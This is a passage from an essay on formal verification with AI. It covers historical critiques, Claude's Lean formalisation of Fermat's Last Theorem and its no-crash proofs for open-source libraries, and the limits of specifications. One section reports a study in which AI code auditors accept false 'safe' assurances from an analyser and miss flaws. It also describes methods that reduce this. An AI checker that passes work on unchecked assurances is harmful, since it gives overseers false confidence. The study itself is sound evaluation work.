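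Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a version of this argument long before AI coding tools, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other and use the result, which exposes errors. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to treat this way, and imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They also doubted the specifications, which for a real system could be as intricate as the program. Translating what people want into a formal text, they argued, would always be an informal step.

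The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof shows what follows from definitions and axioms, but a running program is a physical process. In his view, only experience can show that the machine satisfies the axioms.

Both articles drew angry replies. Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, called an early version of the 1979 essay a "political pamphlet from the Middle Ages". Ten specialists wrote to the journal that published Fetzer's article, complaining that he had misrepresented the aims of their field. The logician Jon Barwise replied more calmly that Fetzer had described the ordinary gap between a mathematical model and the thing it models, which engineers also face when they calculate the load on a bridge.

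Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, revisits the debate over formal verification at a time when engineers have become excited about it, partly because AI agents write programs that people don't fully understand. The objection that nobody will read the proofs is now much weaker, since a proof assistant can check them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model tries again. He accepts that the difficulty will then move to the specification, but expects writing one to be far easier than writing the proof by hand.

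### A short statement and a very long proof

Fermat's Last Theorem is the best case for Kleppmann's view. Anthropic's formal proof has about 13 million lines, but the statement is equivalent to this:

```lean
theorem fermat : ∀ n x y z : ℕ,
    n ≥ 3 → x > 0 → y > 0 → z > 0 →
    x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The last three conditions on the second line exclude zero, because allowing it had made the earlier version of the statement false. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, this short goal was the only Lean code that people wrote for the project. Claude agents wrote the statements of all 29,511 theorems in the proof, and usually checked whether each other's statements were true before trying to prove them. These checks caught several false statements early, but the final theorem did not depend on catching them all, because the kernel would have rejected a proof that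 relied on an unproved false statement.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* adds that comparator matched the theorem's statement with the one already in Mathlib. The work took 11 days, whereas Hales reports that people took about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

Some mathematical statements take thousands of lines of code to formalize. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions within more than 250,000 lines of imported code.

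The table shows what this means for a reader who can carefully check 200 lines of Lean an hour, a rate assumed only for comparison.

| Theorem | Lines needed to judge the statement | Reading time | Code a reader can leave to Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 3 | About a minute | 13 million lines, or 65,000 hours |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 | 28 hours | Over 240,000 lines, or 1,200 hours |
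| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 | Over 50 hours | None, as this is only a statement |

Even 28 hours is far less work than 1,200. But a reader is much more likely to miss something in several days of reading unfamiliar definitions than in a minute of reading three familiar lines.

The difference comes from which definitions Mathlib already has, not from how hard the theorems are. Fermat's theorem is about whole numbers and powers, which Mathlib defines and many people use, while the classification refers to 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. If mathematicians checked definitions of these groups and added them to the library, later theorems about the groups could have short statements too. Mathlib has more than 700 contributors and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales. The social process that De Millo and colleagues valued can therefore continue through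 people reading and reusing definitions, even if nobody reads the proofs.

Unlike the other two statements, the Hodge statement also has no proof, which would be some evidence that its definitions are right.

How much people have to judge also depends on how they want to use the proof. For *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had AI agents compare parts of the Fermat proof with the papers behind it. The papers define a "modular" elliptic curve by equivalent geometric properties, while the Lean code requires a matching sequence of numbers. Asher's audit did not find a formal proof connecting the two definitions, though he found no mathematical error. Someone who only wants to know that Fermat was right can ignore the difference, but someone who wants to reuse the result about modular curves must also judge whether the Lean statement of it means what the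 papers mean. Bastounis and colleagues found the same problem in the Navier–Stokes proof.

### Proofs that 123 libraries won't crash

Software rarely has a specification as short as Fermat's theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a way around this. With the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that *fuzzes* software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

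Each fuzz test contains a small program that passes an input to the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program crash. Fuzzing could never establish this, because there are 2⁸⁰ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and a computer testing a billion every second would need about 38 million years to try them all.

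The proofs also exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, which attackers can sometimes exploit to take over a computer.

"Formally verified" could still mislead a user of these libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits. The guarantee covers 239 fuzz-test entry points, so it does not extend to functions those tests never call. It also applies only within a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, which few laptops or servers use. The checked property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, so an image library that turned every photograph into a black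 square could pass.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified".

The proofs are about compiled code, so users don't have to trust the compiler that produced it. But the RISC-V proof does not apply to the x86 processors in many laptops and servers, because compilers produce different instructions for them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that a similar project for x86 is under way, with a proof that covers one complete Linux program. It describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V. The companies hope to turn their method into a workflow that others can reuse.

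The usual comparison for labour is seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries run to 180 million lines. At the seL4 project's pace, writing them would have taken 18,000 person-years.

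That figure exaggerates the saving, because experts would probably have written shorter proofs. The seL4 proof also establishes much more. It shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, and Tolmach and Klaus point out that experts spent years on that specification. Anthropic avoided most of this work by choosing a property that suits nearly any program and already had tests. AI greatly reduced the effort needed for the proofs, but the project does not show that it would reduce the effort of writing a full specification as much. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel meets the published standard for its data format. That is closer to what seL4's developers did, but engineers had written the standard long before.

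Errors can remain in code that a proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified zlib program written in Lean and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. An extract under the same title on jmason.ie (2026) reports that 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code itself, and that both bugs found were outside the part the proofs covered. The program still needed testing after the proof, but testers could now concentrate on the runtime, where fixes benefit every Lean program.

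### Can AI check the specification too?

If people find specifications hard to judge, they could ask an AI to do it. The critics' second premise requires the property to be judged, but the judge doesn't have to be a person.

AI can help with verification. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how a company used Claude to verify a 30-page cryptography paper. The proofs needed little human involvement, and they exposed a mistake in the paper, which claimed that one protocol hid its secrets perfectly when it hid them almost perfectly. Writing the trusted base was harder than writing the proofs, but reviewers found the base much easier to check when each English theorem appeared beside its Lean version.

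AI-written specifications are still often wrong. Tolmach and Klaus gave an AI translator a false step, from 3ˣ = 5 to 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 45. The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean can prove anything from that assumption, including the false result. A reader who checked only the two equations would think the translation was accurate.

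They also cite an AI agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5 per cent of the time but were faithful only 60.5 per cent of the time, so about a third of the statements that compiled were unfaithful. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written software specifications. If a judge that missed the same share reviewed the compiled mathematical statements and never rejected a faithful one, about 11 per cent of those it accepted would still be unfaithful. The two studies covered different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how an AI reviewer could be useful and still leave many errors.

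### AI auditors that trust reassurance

An AI reviewer that reads another checker's report may rely on it too much, as people can. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether language models search less when a static analyser, which examines code without running it, reports that the code is safe.

Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each containing a function with a known security flaw and its corrected version. Eleven model configurations carried out 16,572 audits, in which they had to call a function vulnerable or safe. The analyser's notes listed risky operations and the checks that protected them. Liu and Gao sometimes replaced true notes with false ones about the same operations. A false assurance claimed that a flawed function contained the missing check, and a false alarm claimed that a corrected function lacked a check it had. The models could have refuted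 both kinds of false note because they could see the code.

The table shows how often one DeepSeek model gave the right verdict.

| Function and false note | With true notes | With false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed function, false assurance | 75% | 64% |
| Corrected function, false alarm | 67% | 79% |

False assurances made the model miss more flaws, while false alarms made it more accurate. A false alarm about a missing check apparently prompted the model to look for the check and find it. The model disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances.

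To compare models, Liu and Gao calculated an asymmetry:

asymmetry = rise in "safe" verdicts from false assurances − rise in "vulnerable" verdicts from false alarms

The researchers measured how much false assurances raised "safe" verdicts and how much false alarms raised "vulnerable" verdicts, each compared with true notes about the same operations. The asymmetry is the difference between the two, so a model that believed both kinds of false note equally would score zero. After seeing this pattern in four configurations, they fixed their prediction and tested seven more models. On average, false assurances raised "safe" verdicts by 11 percentage points, while false alarms lowered "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. The average asymmetry was 16 points rather than 17 because of rounding. Four of the seven models found significantly fewer flaws when they read false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19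 points. No model did significantly worse because of false alarms.

The models could usually recognise a false assurance when asked to check it. In a separate step, the DeepSeek model refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. Its main problem in the audits was therefore that it didn't check the claims. False assurances were probably also a little harder to refute, since the model caught all the false assurances about a function less often than it caught all the false alarms.

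Warnings inside the audit instructions did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64 to 82 per cent on the first set of functions, but on new functions the gain was small and could have been due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a note made no difference. Much like the forcing designs for people, another version asked the model to judge the code before it saw the notes, but this did little against false assurances.

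The most successful method checked each note in a separate request and then showed the auditor which notes the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54 to 66 per cent when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were true. A model from Alibaba gained 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The method needs twice as many requests.

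These results may not apply to the best current models. All eleven configurations came from four Chinese companies, and most ran without extended reasoning. The models saw each function without the rest of the program. Liu and Gao also wrote the false notes so that the code would contradict them, and a real analyser's mistakes might be harder to spot.

The study suggests that a second AI checker may add a green tick but little scrutiny if it reads the first checker's report and accepts its assurances. Asking it a specific question works better. GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative in the Navier–Stokes proof within minutes, but only after researchers had told it which lemma worried them. Asher's audit of the Fermat proof similarly assigned a second agent to challenge the first agent's findings by checking them against the paper and the code.

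### Where the chain of checkers ends

If an AI checks the specification, someone may want to check the AI, and so on. This chain of checks extends from the checker down to the software and hardware it depends on, and from the specification up to what people want.

Further checkers are most useful for checking the checker itself, because the question stays precise. Lean's independent kernels all check whether the same proof is valid, so a disagreement reveals a bug in at least one of them. But every checker runs on a physical computer, and Fetzer was right that confidence in the computer has to come from experience. Even long use is not conclusive, since the bug that allowed Trail of Bits to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

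The question becomes less precise as checking moves up from the code. A team can compare code with a specification, and a specification with written requirements, but eventually it has to ask whether the requirements describe what people want. An AI can help by showing examples and pointing out strange consequences. For instance, it could ask whether an order of exactly £50 should qualify for free delivery. Only the shop's owner can decide that, and they may not have thought about it before.

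In practice, people stop adding checks when another one would cost more than it saves. If *p* is the chance that the work still contains an error, *d* the chance that the next check finds it, and *L* the loss it would cause, the check is worth its cost *k* when

p × d × L > k

In the earlier example, 30 of 695 passes hid an error. If a second check costs £20 per pass and finds half of those errors, it is worth doing when a missed error would cost more than about £930. The second check leaves 15 errors among 680 passes. A third check at the same price that finds half of the remaining errors is worth doing only if a missed error would cost more than about £1,800. If the third check tends to miss the same kinds of error as the second and finds only a tenth of those remaining, the threshold rises to about £9,000.

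A team can therefore stop checking without being certain. A demonstration shop might stop after its tests, while a payment company might run several more checks. The calculation depends on *p* and *d*, which a team can estimate by examining a sample of passes or planting errors.

### When moving the problem is a gain

The cases above suggest four conditions that make judging a specification better than checking the work directly. People should have less to read. They should be able to reuse the specification, so that they can judge it once and apply it many times. Mistakes in it should be easier to see than mistakes in the work. And there should still be people able to judge it.

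| Case | Less to read | Reusable | Mistakes easier to see | People able to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes, by a factor of millions | Yes, Mathlib has the same statement | Yes, trying small numbers exposes many | Many mathematicians |
| Finite simple groups | Yes, but still thousands of lines | Yes, if others adopt the definitions | Only by comparing each group with the literature | A few specialists |
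| 123 libraries | Yes, the fuzz tests already exist | Yes, few programs should crash | Yes for crashes, but wrong output is outside the check | Many programmers |
| seL4 | Yes, though the specification took years | Yes, for every system built on the kernel | Partly, as it leaves out details of the code | Experts in formal methods |
| AI-written tests for payments | Yes, a few short tests | Hardly, they fit one function | No, the missing case leaves no trace | Most programmers |

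The Hodge statement is not in the table because there is no proof for it to replace. It could still become a gain, since every attempt to prove the conjecture in Lean could use the same 10,000 lines.

Even a short statement needs a reader who understands it, because writing "there exist" instead of "for all" changes only one symbol but makes Fermat's theorem trivial. The payment tests are also short, but a reviewer who reads only the tests may be worse off than one who reads the retry loop, because the repeated request is visible in the loop.

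Reuse can also spread a mistake, because a wrong definition in a popular library affects every theorem that depends on it, just as CrowdStrike's definition with 21 fields affected every file that the validator checked. But reuse also means that more people might notice the error, if they examine the definition, and one correction repairs every use.

The least certain condition is that people remain able to judge, because their ability can change over time. AI agents already write most of the definitions in some projects, and a team that leaves every failed check to an agent may lose practice in questioning a specification. Succinct's side-by-side display makes that questioning easier for people who know the subject, but it can't replace their knowledge.

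A specification written in plain terms can let more people judge whether it is right. For the payment service, a team could replace the narrow tests with the rule that one order leads to at most one charge, and have software try thousands of combinations of late, lost and repeated replies. A shop owner who cannot read the retry loop could still understand that rule, and could point out that it is wrong because the shop now charges separately for delivery.
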